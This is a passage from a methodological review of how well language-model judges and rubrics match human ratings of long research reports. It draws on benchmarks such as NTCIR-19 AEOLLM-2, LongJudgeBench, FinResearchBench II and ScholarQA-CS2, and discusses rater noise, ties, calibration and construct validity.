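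The researchers also tested the judges on answers altered in ways meant to leave their quality unchanged. Relative to its original value, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 2.6% when words were replaced with synonyms and by 10.7%, from about 69% to 62%, when characters were added, deleted or swapped. But the researchers still measured accuracy against human preferences for the original answers, and readers might also think less of an answer full of typing errors. The other tests avoid this problem because they didn't change the text. Swapping the order of the answers lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout by about two percentage points and barely affected GPT-4o. Preferences were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in 4.7% of tests with GPT-4o and 15.3% with Gemini.

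### When experts and lay raters notice different things

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people in distress in three ways: without a role, as a close friend and as a therapist. They measured how much each reply comforted the user, reframed the situation, and endorsed the user's view of what had happened and who was to blame. Two annotators from a counselling programme rated 60 of the replies. Ninety-four adults without this training rated 90 replies, including those 60, as did two model judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5.

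| Agreement between | Comforting | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two trained annotators | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Individual lay raters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Lay average and trained average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Qwen and trained average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude and trained average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The row for individual lay raters shows an intraclass correlation, and the other rows show a weighted kappa. On endorsement, the models appear to agree with the trained annotators better than the annotators agreed with each other. Chi and colleagues point out that averaging two people's scores removes some of their individual errors and makes the result easier to match, so the higher agreement doesn't mean the models are better raters.

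The lay raters, by majority vote, identified only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained annotators marked. They rated the three kinds of reply about equally helpful, with average scores of 2.73 to 2.87 out of 4, although the "friend" endorsed more and reframed less than the "therapist". Those similar scores may not be a mistake, because the difference in endorsement was only about a third of a standard deviation and the study did not measure whether endorsement harmed anyone.

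Some of this probably applies to informational answers. Suppose a councillor asks how to extend the life of the diesel fleet "since electric buses always cost more". The councillor might find an answer that accepts this assumption helpful, but a transport engineer would object to it. A general helpfulness score might not reflect the fault, and raters without the relevant knowledge might miss it even if the rubric included a criterion for it. But the gap between lay and trained raters may be a different size for informational answers, because raters can look up the price of a bus but can't check who was to blame for a stranger's quarrel.

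### Noise and real disagreement

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes two sources of disagreement. Noise comes from inattention, unclear guidelines and mistakes, while "signal" comes from differences in the raters' beliefs and experiences. More raters help with noise because their random errors tend to cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates by how much:

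reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of raters and r is the correlation between two individual raters. *PainterBench* (2026) applies the formula to ratings of the creativity of drawings, where r was 0.39. The average of eight raters' scores then has a reliability of 0.84. With three raters, the usual number in the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed, it would be 0.66.

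The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent. If nobody on the panel knows what a bus battery costs, everyone may accept the same invented price, and a larger panel will only make the wrong score look more reliable.

Averaging also can't resolve a real difference in needs. Suppose five engineers give the long, analytical Answer A a 9 and the short, clear Answer B a 5, while five councillors do the reverse. Both answers average 7, a score that nobody gave. Adding more raters in the same proportions would only make the 7 more precise. Kamoda and colleagues' scale for the amount of information can be even more misleading. If one rater thinks an answer has too little information (−1) and another thinks it has too much (1), the average is 0, which means exactly the right amount.

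In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why people disagree about which of two chatbot responses is better. Raters disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one large dataset, MultiPref, and 24% in another, HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and identified likely causes, sometimes more than one per pair.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
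| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. This is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters. If two responses differ in length, researchers can always attribute the disagreement to length, even if one rater was careless.

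A better test is to ask the same people again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons of chatbot responses after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 74% of the time when they had first called it much better, but only 59% when they had called it slightly better. Disagreements over slight preferences may therefore contain a lot of noise. People can also change their standards between ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a person who gave scores of 87 and 54, on different occasions, to a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers suggest that people form some preferences while answering, especially when several reasonable standards conflict.

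*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of real disagreement. Three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. Their intraclass correlations were between 0.09 and 0.30, and they disagreed most about responses concerning suicide and self-harm. Some gaps between raters were consistent and as large as 1.69 points on a five-point scale, which random mistakes would not explain.

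In interviews, the psychiatrists described different approaches to treatment. One prioritized safety, another keeping the person engaged, and another the person's cultural background. These differences suggest that the consistent gap between their scores wasn't just a difference in strictness, which researchers could correct for by subtracting it. An average of their scores would not represent any of the three approaches. With only three psychiatrists, the study can't show how common such divisions are, but it shows that expertise and a shared rubric don't always remove them.

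For the bus question, researchers could have some raters score the same answers twice to estimate the noise in their scores. If the engineers and councillors are each consistent but still disagree with each other, researchers should publish the two groups' scores separately. A rubric could also specify the reader, for example "a councillor with ten minutes to spare", so that raters don't have to guess how much detail the answer needs. This should remove some of the disagreement.

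## How closely do model judges match human scores?

On narrow yes-or-no criteria, model judges can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. The evidence is mixed for broad qualities such as insight, partly because some of the "human" scores began as a model's suggestions.

### The NTCIR-19 competition

In 2026, the AEOLLM-2 competition at the NTCIR-19 conference tested automatic scoring methods on 640 research reports with a median length of about 9,600 tokens. According to *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task*, the organisers chose 40 questions, 29 in Chinese and 11 in English, and wrote four prompts for each. Some prompts encouraged detailed, balanced reports, while others tended to produce thin or biased ones, so the reports varied in quality. Four systems (Gemini, Grok, Perplexity and Mita) answered every prompt.

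Ten teams took part, and eight entered the final round, which used the half of the reports whose human scores the organisers had kept hidden. For each question, the organisers compared each method's ranking of the reports with the human ranking, then averaged the results over the questions. They also measured pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs of reports that the method put in the same order as the human scores.

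| Dimension | Best Spearman correlation | Best pairwise accuracy | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.69 | 75.3% | RSLIR |
| Insight | 0.69 | 74.3% | RSLIR |
| Instruction following | 0.54 | 63.5% | RSLIR |
| Readability | 0.52 | 68.8% | SCUNLP |
| Weighted total | 0.71 | 78.0% | RSLIR |

Even on comprehensiveness and insight, the best method got about one pair in four wrong. RSLIR had DeepSeek-V4-Flash score one dimension at a time, criterion by criterion, which worked better than simply asking a model for scores. But half of the eight teams' purpose-built methods had a lower correlation for the weighted total than the 0.62 achieved by GLM-4.7, a general-purpose model the organisers used as a baseline.

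### Human scores that began with a model

The organisers produced the human scores in two ways, which may partly explain why judges in the table seem good at assessing insight and poor at assessing readability. For comprehensiveness, insight and instruction following, a program retrieved relevant evidence, a language model proposed scores, and annotators changed the scores where they thought it necessary. For readability, two annotators scored each report themselves, and a third settled large disagreements.

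A proposed score can influence the person who reviews it. Suppose an annotator would have given a bus report 6 for insight, but sees a model's suggestion of 8 and settles on 7. Another model that also gives 8 then looks closer to human opinion than it is. The organisers don't report how often annotators changed the suggestions, so nobody can tell how much this raised the correlations. It can't be the only influence, because the scores for instruction following also began as model suggestions, and the best correlation there was only 0.54.

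The readability scores also depend partly on bias, which may make them harder to predict. Random disagreement between annotators limits how well any method can do, but probably not enough to explain the result. The averaged scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.76, which would allow a perfect judge to reach a correlation of about √0.76, or 0.87. The actual maximum may be somewhat lower because the organisers calculated the methods' correlations within each question, where the reports may differ less than across the whole set.

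The competition therefore doesn't show that judges assess insight better than readability. Its results also don't support the idea that insight is best judged by comparison. THUFAITH, which had four judges compare reports on insight, got the lowest correlation on that dimension (0.36). LINKLab, which also used comparisons, reached 0.64, still below RSLIR, which scored reports separately. But the labels may also explain these differences, since human scores that began as a model's ratings could correlate better with methods that rate reports in a similar way.

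### Criterion order and ties

RSLIR found that changing the order of the criteria in the prompt changed the scores far more than rerunning the same prompt did. The team therefore scored every report with the criteria in their original order and again in reverse, then averaged the results. A judge that gives the same score twice can seem reliable even if reordering the criteria would change that score.

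SCUNLP identified ties as a major source of error for judges that give one overall score per dimension. Suppose people score four reports 5.5, 6.0, 6.5 and 7.0, and a judge scores them 7, 7, 8 and 8. The judge puts no pair in the wrong order, and its Spearman correlation is 0.89. But it ties two of the six pairs, and a tie counts as correct only if the human scores are tied too, so the judge's pairwise accuracy is 67%.

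In the official readability results, RSLIR and the baseline model DeepSeek-V3.2 both had a Spearman correlation of 0.40, but RSLIR's accuracy was 63% and DeepSeek's was 44%. Tied scores are a likely reason for the gap. SCUNLP avoided ties by scoring about twenty criteria separately and taking a weighted sum. TMUHLLA kept a single overall score and used a second set of scores only to break ties. It placed third on the weighted total.

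### LongJudgeBench

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* introduced LongJudgeBench, which combines six datasets with human judgements of texts averaging about 9,250 tokens. The researchers tested eight judges by running seven models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. Each judge worked in four settings: without help, with a rubric, with reference material such as an expert's report or the correct answer, and with both a rubric and reference material. The table shows the average accuracy of the eight judges in the first three settings.

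| Dataset | What the judge decides | No help | Rubric | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | Which research report is better | 55% | 71% | 63% |
| RealDeepResearch | Which report has better structure and presentation and less bias | 42% | 48% | 42% |
| SurGE, structure | Which scientific survey is better organised | 55% | 62% | 61% |
| SurGE, content | Which scientific survey has better content | 58% | 49% | 54% |
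| WritingPreferenceBench | Which piece of creative writing people prefer | 58% | 58% | – |
| VerifyBench | Whether a long solution reaches the right answer | 55% | 55% | 82% |
| MA | Which systematic review has more insight | 52% | 48% | 50% |

Rubrics helped most on *DeepResearch Bench*. GPT-5.2's agreement with the human scores rose from 47% to 71%, and that of GPT-4o-mini, a much older and weaker model, rose from 38% to 69%. With the rubric, all eight judges reached between 69% and 72% agreement, so the choice of judge hardly mattered. The experts who scored these reports agreed with each other 68% of the time. These are the same 200 Chinese reports that Du and colleagues used to test RACE, so the result is not independent of the 71.3% they found.

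Some of the improvement probably comes from fewer ties, because a total over many criteria can take more values than a single score. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy almost doubled, but its Spearman correlation rose proportionally less, from 0.28 to 0.41. Ties can also explain why a judge's accuracy is below 50% even when the judge is no worse than chance. On RealDeepResearch without help, GPT-4o-mini had the lowest accuracy of the eight judges (35%) but the highest Spearman correlation (0.35).

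On the medical dataset, MA, rubrics lowered the accuracy of all eight model judges. Eight graduate students with backgrounds in medicine or biology had compared the insight in pairs of AI-written systematic reviews, which gather and weigh the existing studies on a question. The average drop of four percentage points amounts to fewer than four of the 90 comparisons, and the eight results aren't independent because every judge saw the same comparisons. More seriously, the judges' accuracy was close to chance in every setting. GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts on 56% of the pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the reviews.

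The drop on the content of scientific surveys is harder to dismiss because it averaged nine points over 246 pairs, and all eight judges again did worse with the rubric. A rubric can make a judge more consistent and still reduce its agreement with experts. GPT-5.2 fell from 33% to 20% on content, and its ranking correlated negatively with the experts' (Spearman −0.34), but it improved from 42% to 72% on the structure of the same surveys.

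Model judges did well on insight in the NTCIR-19 competition but no better than chance on medical reviews. This may be because people alone produced the medical labels, while the competition's labels began with a model. The competition also included reports from prompts designed to produce different levels of quality, which are easier to rank than reviews from similar systems. A third possible reason is that judging insight in medicine requires specialist knowledge. We can't tell from these studies how much each of these differences matters, but good results on general reports don't guarantee good results on a specialist subject.

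Qwen3-Max scored two flawed answers in the benchmark more than three points higher than humans did. In the first example, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens on simulation software but included only a few sentences on orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. The second question was about a technology called Streamable HTTP, but the answer mostly described a different way of streaming data. Qwen3-Max treated the two as the same and gave the answer 8.85, while the human score was 5.37. A rater who didn't know the subject could easily have made the second mistake too.

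### One set of reports, two benchmarks

RealDeepResearch is very probably the same set of 640 reports used in the NTCIR-19 competition, although the papers describing them don't say so. Both have 29 Chinese and 11 English questions, four prompts per question, the same four systems and a median report length of 9,610 tokens. The annotation procedure and its intraclass correlation of 0.76 are also identical, and the two papers share five authors.

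RealDeepResearch uses only the combined score for structure, presentation and bias, which the competition called readability. The judges' low accuracy on RealDeepResearch and the low correlations for readability in the competition are therefore based on the same human scores. Both results show that many judges and methods predict this score poorly, but they shouldn't count as independent findings about readability.

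### Agreement on narrow criteria

*FinResearchBench II* provides the strongest evidence that a model judge can replace a person. Three financial analysts, each with about ten years of experience, and three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) decided whether financial reports met yes-or-no criteria, with 4,052 verdicts each.

| Pairs compared | Average agreement | Mean kappa |
|---|---|---|
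| A model and an analyst | 84.8% | 0.694 |
| Two analysts | 81.1% | 0.622 |

Every comparison here is between individuals, so averaging can't explain the models' higher agreement, as it could in the study by Chi and colleagues. A more likely explanation is that the models made fewer careless mistakes. Suppose each analyst misreads 10% of the criteria at random and a model misreads 5%. Two analysts then agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of verdicts, while a model and an analyst agree on 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%. Both figures are close to the real agreement rates.

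The test favoured the models in some ways. Language models had written the criteria from the reports, so the wording may have suited other models. The judges also saw only the question, the report and the criterion, so they couldn't check a figure against its source.

The analysts disagreed more often when the models did. They were unanimous 83% of the time when all three models gave the same verdict, but only 40% of the time when the models were split. Verdicts on insight criteria were slightly less stable than those on the rest. When the researchers ran the same prompt three times, at least one verdict changed on 10.0% of the insight criteria, compared with 6.9% of the instruction-following criteria.

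The benchmark kept a criterion only if the three models agreed on it for all ten reports on a question, and 25.5% of the 14,450 candidates passed. A requirement this strict can reject most criteria even when the models usually agree. In the test with analysts, the models were unanimous on 85% of verdicts. If unanimity were equally likely for each report and independent between reports, only 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, of criteria would pass. A filter like this makes scoring more reliable, but it may also remove the criteria that require the most judgement.

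*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also found close agreement on narrow criteria. Each criterion requires a report to cover a particular link between two topics on Wikipedia. For a report on early dungeon-exploration games, one criterion was covering how players copied save files to get around permanent death. Two people independently labelled each of 3,695 verdicts as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.84, and a third person resolved the disagreements. The table shows three judges' macro F1 against these labels.

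| Judge | Three levels | Two levels (partial counts as unmet) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.806 | 0.893 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.718 | 0.840 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.630 | 0.865 |

All three judges matched human scores better with two levels than with three, partly because confusing "partially satisfied" with "not satisfied" no longer counts as an error. DeepSeek scored well below Qwen with three levels but above it with two, so the number of levels also affects which judge looks better. Sharma and colleagues found lower agreement, between 0.72 and 0.76, for met-or-unmet verdicts on the more varied criteria of *ResearchRubrics*.

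Partial credit also caused disagreement in a test on student essays. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash apply 27 criteria to chemistry answers of about 120 words that teaching assistants had already graded. The model agreed with the assistants on 78.0% of 819 verdicts, and on 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. In a separate run, it agreed on only 5 of 32 answers for one criterion, "partially explains" the link between two kinds of energy. Another criterion gave credit for the full explanation. The assistants probably awarded one or the other, while the model seems to have treated a full explanation as meeting both. A judge can therefore misapply such criteria if the rubric doesn't say that only one should apply.

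Even if a judge assesses every criterion correctly, its overall scores can correlate poorly with human ratings because of the way the rubric combines the verdicts. Huang and colleagues had three experts rate 72 reports, six on each of 12 questions, and compared their overall ratings with two scores calculated from the same verdicts. The plain share of criteria met had an average Spearman correlation of 0.60 with the experts' ratings, while the benchmark's own formula reached 0.83. That formula gives each main branch of a topic equal weight when measuring breadth, and gives extra credit for following a chain of related facts when measuring depth. The exact figures are uncertain because the sample is small.

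### When two judges reach different conclusions

Rao and Callison-Burch also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash score three deep research systems on ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research with 931 expert-written criteria. The two judges gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53. No people checked these verdicts, so the study doesn't show which judge was right when they disagreed.

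The judges disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, such as whether a report assesses the limitations of a method, compared with 21.5% overall. They disagreed even more on criteria with numerical thresholds (36.7%), though this is based on only 30 verdicts. They disagreed less than average on criteria containing words about depth (14.3%). These categories are rough because the researchers sorted the criteria by keyword. Still, the result for critical analysis is consistent with *FinResearchBench II*, where insight criteria were slightly less stable.

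Gemini was the more lenient judge. In 452 of the 600 disagreements, it marked a criterion as met and Claude did not. This affected the comparison between the top two systems.

| Judge | Gemini's deep research system | OpenAI's deep research system | p-value of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.692 | 0.620 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.810 | 0.771 | 0.219 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two systems were equally good. The researchers estimated it by randomly swapping the systems' scores on each question thousands of times. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the gap is statistically significant with Claude as judge but not with Gemini as judge. Both judges put Gemini's system first, but the original ResearcherBench study, which used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge, had OpenAI's system slightly ahead, at 0.703 to 0.693. The order of the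 top two is therefore uncertain, though all three judges placed the third system, Grok, last.

In *FinResearchBench II*, removing any one of the three judges left the ranking of ten systems almost unchanged. The only change was a swap between ChatGPT and Qwen, whose scores were 46.69% and 46.65%. Some of this stability arose because the benchmark had already discarded the criteria on which its judges disagreed.

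### Calibrating a judge to a person

A judge may differ from a person only because it uses the scale differently. Suppose a judge gives three bus answers 7, 8 and 9, and the transport engineer gives them 3, 5 and 7. The rule "double the judge's score and subtract 11" produces all three of the engineer's scores, and would turn a new score of 8.5 into a 6. Adjusting scores to match human ratings in this way is called calibration. A rule like this corrects the judge's leniency, but it can't change which of two answers scores higher.

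Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) introduced *LLM-Rubric*, an influential early method for combining several scores. They asked GPT-3.5 nine questions about conversations with an IT help assistant, including how natural, concise and well cited the replies were. For each question, they recorded the probability the model gave to every possible rating, not just its top choice. A small neural network then used these probabilities to predict how a particular person would rate the conversation. Part of the network was the same for everyone, and part was fitted to each rater's habits.

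The researchers trained the network on 741 ratings that 24 annotators gave to synthetic conversations. They tested it on 223 real conversations, which 13 of the same annotators had held and rated themselves. The table shows how well different methods predicted overall satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 4. The error is the root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight.

| Method | Error | Correlation with the ratings |
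|---|---|---|
| The same average rating for every conversation | 0.82 | – |
| GPT-3.5's own overall rating | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| The overall rating, calibrated to each person | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| All nine questions, calibrated to each person | 0.42 | 0.35 |

GPT-3.5's own rating was less accurate than giving every conversation the same score. Calibrating that rating helped only a little, and most of the improvement came from adding the other eight questions. When the network was not fitted to individual raters, the error rose from 0.42 to 0.60 and the correlation fell to 0.20.

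The correlation of 0.35 in the last row of the table is surprisingly low. A method that halves the error of a constant guess would normally have a correlation of about √(1 − 0.5²), or 0.87, with the ratings. Hashemi and colleagues may have calculated the correlation separately for each rater, which would ignore the method's success in predicting which raters are strict and which are lenient. Until someone explains the difference, it seems safer to rely on the lower figure, which suggests that the method was only moderately good at telling better conversations from worse ones.

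GPT-3.5 is obsolete, and help-desk conversations are much shorter than research reports, but several teams in the NTCIR-19 competition used the same idea of learning from human scores. ISLab, which came a close second on the weighted total, automatically revised its prompt to reduce errors on reports that people had scored. LINKLab trained a small model on human preferences. The weakness of all such methods is that they learn the habits of the people who supplied the scores. If a city wants to predict what its councillors will think of a report on buses, it needs a judge calibrated on ratings from councillors rather than engineers.

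### When can a judge stand in for a rater?

A model judge can reasonably replace a human rater for criteria such as "gives the cost of a depot charger" if the team first tests it on similar reports. Several people should score a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, which could influence them. The team can then compare how closely the judge agrees with each person to how closely two people agree with each other.

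Measuring a judge's agreement with people requires a fairly large sample. If a judge agrees with a person on 85 of 100 verdicts, the 95% interval runs from about 78% to 92%, which is too wide to show whether the judge does better or worse than a second person who would agree on 81%. With 1,000 verdicts at the same agreement rate, the interval narrows to about 83% to 87%. The verdicts should also come from many reports, since one error in interpreting a report may make the judge's verdicts wrong on several criteria.

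Using three model judges can reduce human work. In the test with financial analysts, the models disagreed on 15% of the verdicts, so a team that sent only those to people would save most of the labour. People should still check some of the unanimous verdicts, because models can share a misunderstanding, as they might about Streamable HTTP.

A model judge may be good enough to separate strong reports from weak ones on a broad quality like insight, or to rank systems by their average scores over many questions. It is not yet a safe replacement for a human expert when choosing between two good reports on a specialist subject. For example, if two reports on electric buses differ mainly in how they analyse battery ageing, a transport engineer should read them. A benchmark should report a tie when two systems are so close that a different judge could reverse their order.

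## What would show that a rubric measures what it names?

A judge can agree closely with people and still measure something other than the quality it is supposed to score. Suppose a judge scores bus reports for insight, and councillors usually prefer the report with the higher score. The score might reflect insight, but it might also reflect the number of facts or a general impression that one report is better. Researchers in educational testing use the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

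Sometimes a rubric's label is misleading. *Deep-Reporter* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scores reports that combine text with pictures. Its instructions for scoring "richness" ask the judge whether the number and variety of images suit the text, so a section with no images can get 7 to 10 points if it doesn't need any. Three experts also rated 30 reports on each dimension without seeing the judge's scores, which is a good design. But even perfect agreement on richness would only show that the judge and the experts assess images alike, not how much information a report contains.

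### Why overall preference is not enough

Researchers often validate a benchmark by asking people which of two reports they prefer overall, then checking how often the benchmark gives that report the higher score. This check may not show which quality the benchmark measures, because good reports tend to be good in several ways at once. Suppose that in 80 of 100 pairs of bus reports, the same report has both more facts and better analysis, and readers prefer it. In the other 20, one report has more facts and the other has better analysis, and readers choose each kind half the time. A judge that measures insight and a judge that only counts facts would each agree with readers in 90 of the 100 pairs.

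| Judge (invented results) | Agrees with overall preference | Agrees with careful ratings of insight |
|---|---|---|
| Measures insight | 90 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Counts facts | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

Both judges match overall preference equally well, so that agreement doesn't show which one measures insight. If readers choose reports mainly for clarity, even a sound insight score will agree poorly with their preferences and look worthless.

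A more direct check is to have people rate insight itself, using the judge's definition and without seeing its scores. Researchers should compare their ratings with the judge's scores for individual answers as well as for system averages. But a halo effect can distort people's ratings, so researchers can also change one quality and leave the rest alone, as Wu and colleagues tried to do when they edited reports to test CompareDR. If someone deletes the break-even calculation from a bus report but keeps the facts, the insight score should fall and the readability score should stay about the same. Researchers can also measure what readers manage to do with a report, a check that matters most for helpfulness.

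### The ScholarQA-CS2 study

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, a study from the Allen Institute for AI, compares two ways of checking a judge: against overall preference and against ratings of each quality. It examines ScholarQA-CS2, the institute's benchmark of real computer science questions. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores each report on four measures, and the benchmark averages the scores.

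| Measure | What the judge estimates |
|---|---|
| Answer recall | The share of necessary points that the report covers |
| Answer relevance | The share of paragraphs that directly address the question |
| Citation precision | The share of citations that at least partly support their claims |
| Citation recall | The share of claims that their citations fully support |

Answer recall is a form of richness. All four measures are more concrete than insight, so a method that can't validate them is unlikely to validate an insight score.

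The researchers hired five experts, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree. In each comparison, an expert read reports from three systems on the same question and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals according to personal preference, with ties allowed. Each comparison took 45 to 50 minutes. The 200 comparisons covered six systems and produced 600 pairs of reports. Two experts judged each pair.

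The two experts gave the same verdict on only 55.0% of pairs. With three possible verdicts, guessing would give about 33% if all three were equally common. The judge's overall score agreed with the experts on 51.6% of pairs, almost as often as they agreed with each other. The paper also reports 82.9% agreement between the experts when pairs that only one of them called a tie count as half an agreement. This can't be right as described, because half credit for every remaining pair would raise 55.0% to just 77.5%.

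The table shows how well the judge's scores correlated with the experts' preferences, using a version of Kendall's coefficient that allows for ties.

| Level of comparison | All pairs | Pairs on which the experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Systems, without Elicit | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Individual answers | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Answer-level agreement was much weaker than system-level agreement, even when both experts had the same preference. Random errors in the judge's scores can cause this gap. Suppose every report from System X is half a point better than System Y's report on the same question, and the judge's scores have random errors of about 1.5 points. On a single question, the judge picks the better report only 59% of the time. Over 100 questions, the error in each system's average shrinks to about 0.15 points, and the judge ranks the two systems correctly 99% of the time.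 Averaging doesn't remove a constant bias, though. If the judge adds a point to every report with a confident tone, a system that always sounds confident will keep that advantage however many questions there are.

The system-level figures are also fragile because six systems form only 15 pairs, and reversing one pair changes the coefficient by 0.13. Most of the disagreement came from Elicit, a commercial research assistant that the judge ranked second and the experts ranked fifth. The researchers suspect that converting all the reports to one format made Elicit's look worse to people. That is plausible, but they removed Elicit after seeing the results, so 0.40 is a fairer summary than 0.70 or 1.00.

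### Agreement on each measure

For another 45 questions, the experts rated each measure separately before giving their overall preference, which raised the time per comparison to 90 minutes. Four of them first chose 20 existing questions in or near their own fields and judged the answers as "near-experts", in the study's terms. Then all five wrote 25 new questions about subjects they knew intimately, often from their own research, and judged the answers as "deep-experts". The table shows how often the judge's score on a measure agreed with the experts' overall preference and with their ratings on that measure.

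| Judge's score | Near-experts: preference | Near-experts: same measure | Deep-experts: preference | Deep-experts: same measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of the four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

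Among near-experts, answer recall had a correlation of 0.00 with overall preference but 0.49 with the same people's ratings of coverage. A researcher who had only the first figure might have discarded the measure. Citation precision correlated no better with people's ratings of it than with overall preference.

Even the better figures show a lot of disagreement, partly because the study collected ratings from the experts and the judge in different ways. For coverage, the experts rated on a five-point scale whether a report covered everything they expected, while the judge checked it against a list of necessary points. For citations, each expert picked five to eight central claims, which were often not the ones the judge had checked. In a follow-up, 15 researchers checked 80 of the same claims as the judge. They agreed with it 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported and 75%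 on whether a citation supported its claim. In 85% of the disagreements over full support, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher did not.

The experts also wanted different things from a report. One expert's preferences most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and recall, while another's depended more on citation recall and relevance. "Overall preference" therefore combined different standards, and no single measure could have predicted it for every expert.

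### Who judges, and which systems they compare

On all four measures, the judge's scores correlated less well with the deep-experts' ratings than with the near-experts'. For answer recall, the correlation was 0.49 with near-experts and 0.21 with deep-experts. The researchers conclude that the judge is better at imitating someone with general knowledge of the field than at imitating a specialist. This makes sense, since an engineer who has spent years on bus batteries will expect points whose absence a general transport planner wouldn't notice. But the evidence is weak, because the two settings had different questions, a different number of experts and one different system, and they contained only 60 and 75 pairs of reports. The percentages in the table also don't show a consistent drop.

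The choice of systems had a much larger effect. The researchers recalculated agreement on overall preference for different subsets of the six systems.

| Systems compared | Two experts agree | Judge agrees with experts |
|---|---|---|
| The two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| The three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| One good, one middling, one poor | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| The best and the worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |

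The same judge with the same instructions can therefore appear to agree with experts 43% or 84% of the time, depending on which systems are tested. A benchmark's validation can look impressive just because it includes a weak system, and agreement rates are hard to compare between benchmarks that tested different systems. Changing the judge had a much smaller effect, with agreement ranging from 51.5% to 57.1% across six judge configurations, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

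The study recommends using overall preference only to check the ranking of systems. To validate a particular measure, researchers should have people rate answers on it using instructions that mirror the judge's. They should also report who the raters were, which systems they compared and where people and the judge disagreed. If a benchmark tests specialist knowledge, specialists should write the questions and judge the answers. If the judge is meant to stand in for general readers, near-experts may be more suitable. The study had only five experts, too few to establish how large these effects are elsewhere, but its advice doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

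Few benchmarks meet this standard. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* lists 12 that researchers validated against human judgements, but they designed a human check of every measure for only one, ScholarQA-CS2.

### When raters see the judge's score first

Some studies ask people whether they accept the judge's scores instead of asking them to score the answers themselves. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Tale of Two Graphs* to support their evaluation of DualGraph, a deep research system. A judge had scored ten reports, five from DualGraph and five from OpenAI's system, on 254 criteria from *DeepResearch Bench*. Five people with research experience read each report, the reference report, and the judge's score and reasoning for every criterion, then marked each score as "reasonable" or "unreasonable".

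They endorsed 97.5% of the scores, and all five endorsed the score on 88.6% of the criteria. The study's design makes high figures likely, though Shi and colleagues call the result strong evidence that the judge is reliable. Like the annotators who corrected a model's suggested scores in the NTCIR-19 competition, these raters never gave an independent score. They only had to say whether the judge's score was reasonable. A rater who would have given a bus report 5 for insight might accept either a 4 or a 7 with a fluent explanation, so an endorsement doesn't show which score is right.

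The ScholarQA-CS2 study shows how strongly a judge's verdict can influence people. Experts reviewed 151 cases in which they had disagreed with the judge about whether a passage was relevant, this time seeing the judge's answer and, where available, its reasoning. They kept their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time, and otherwise switched to the judge's answer or called the difference subjective. Near-experts switched more often, while deep-experts more often called the difference subjective. Some of the switches probably corrected real mistakes, but most of the disagreements might never have appeared if the experts had seen the judge's verdicts from the start.

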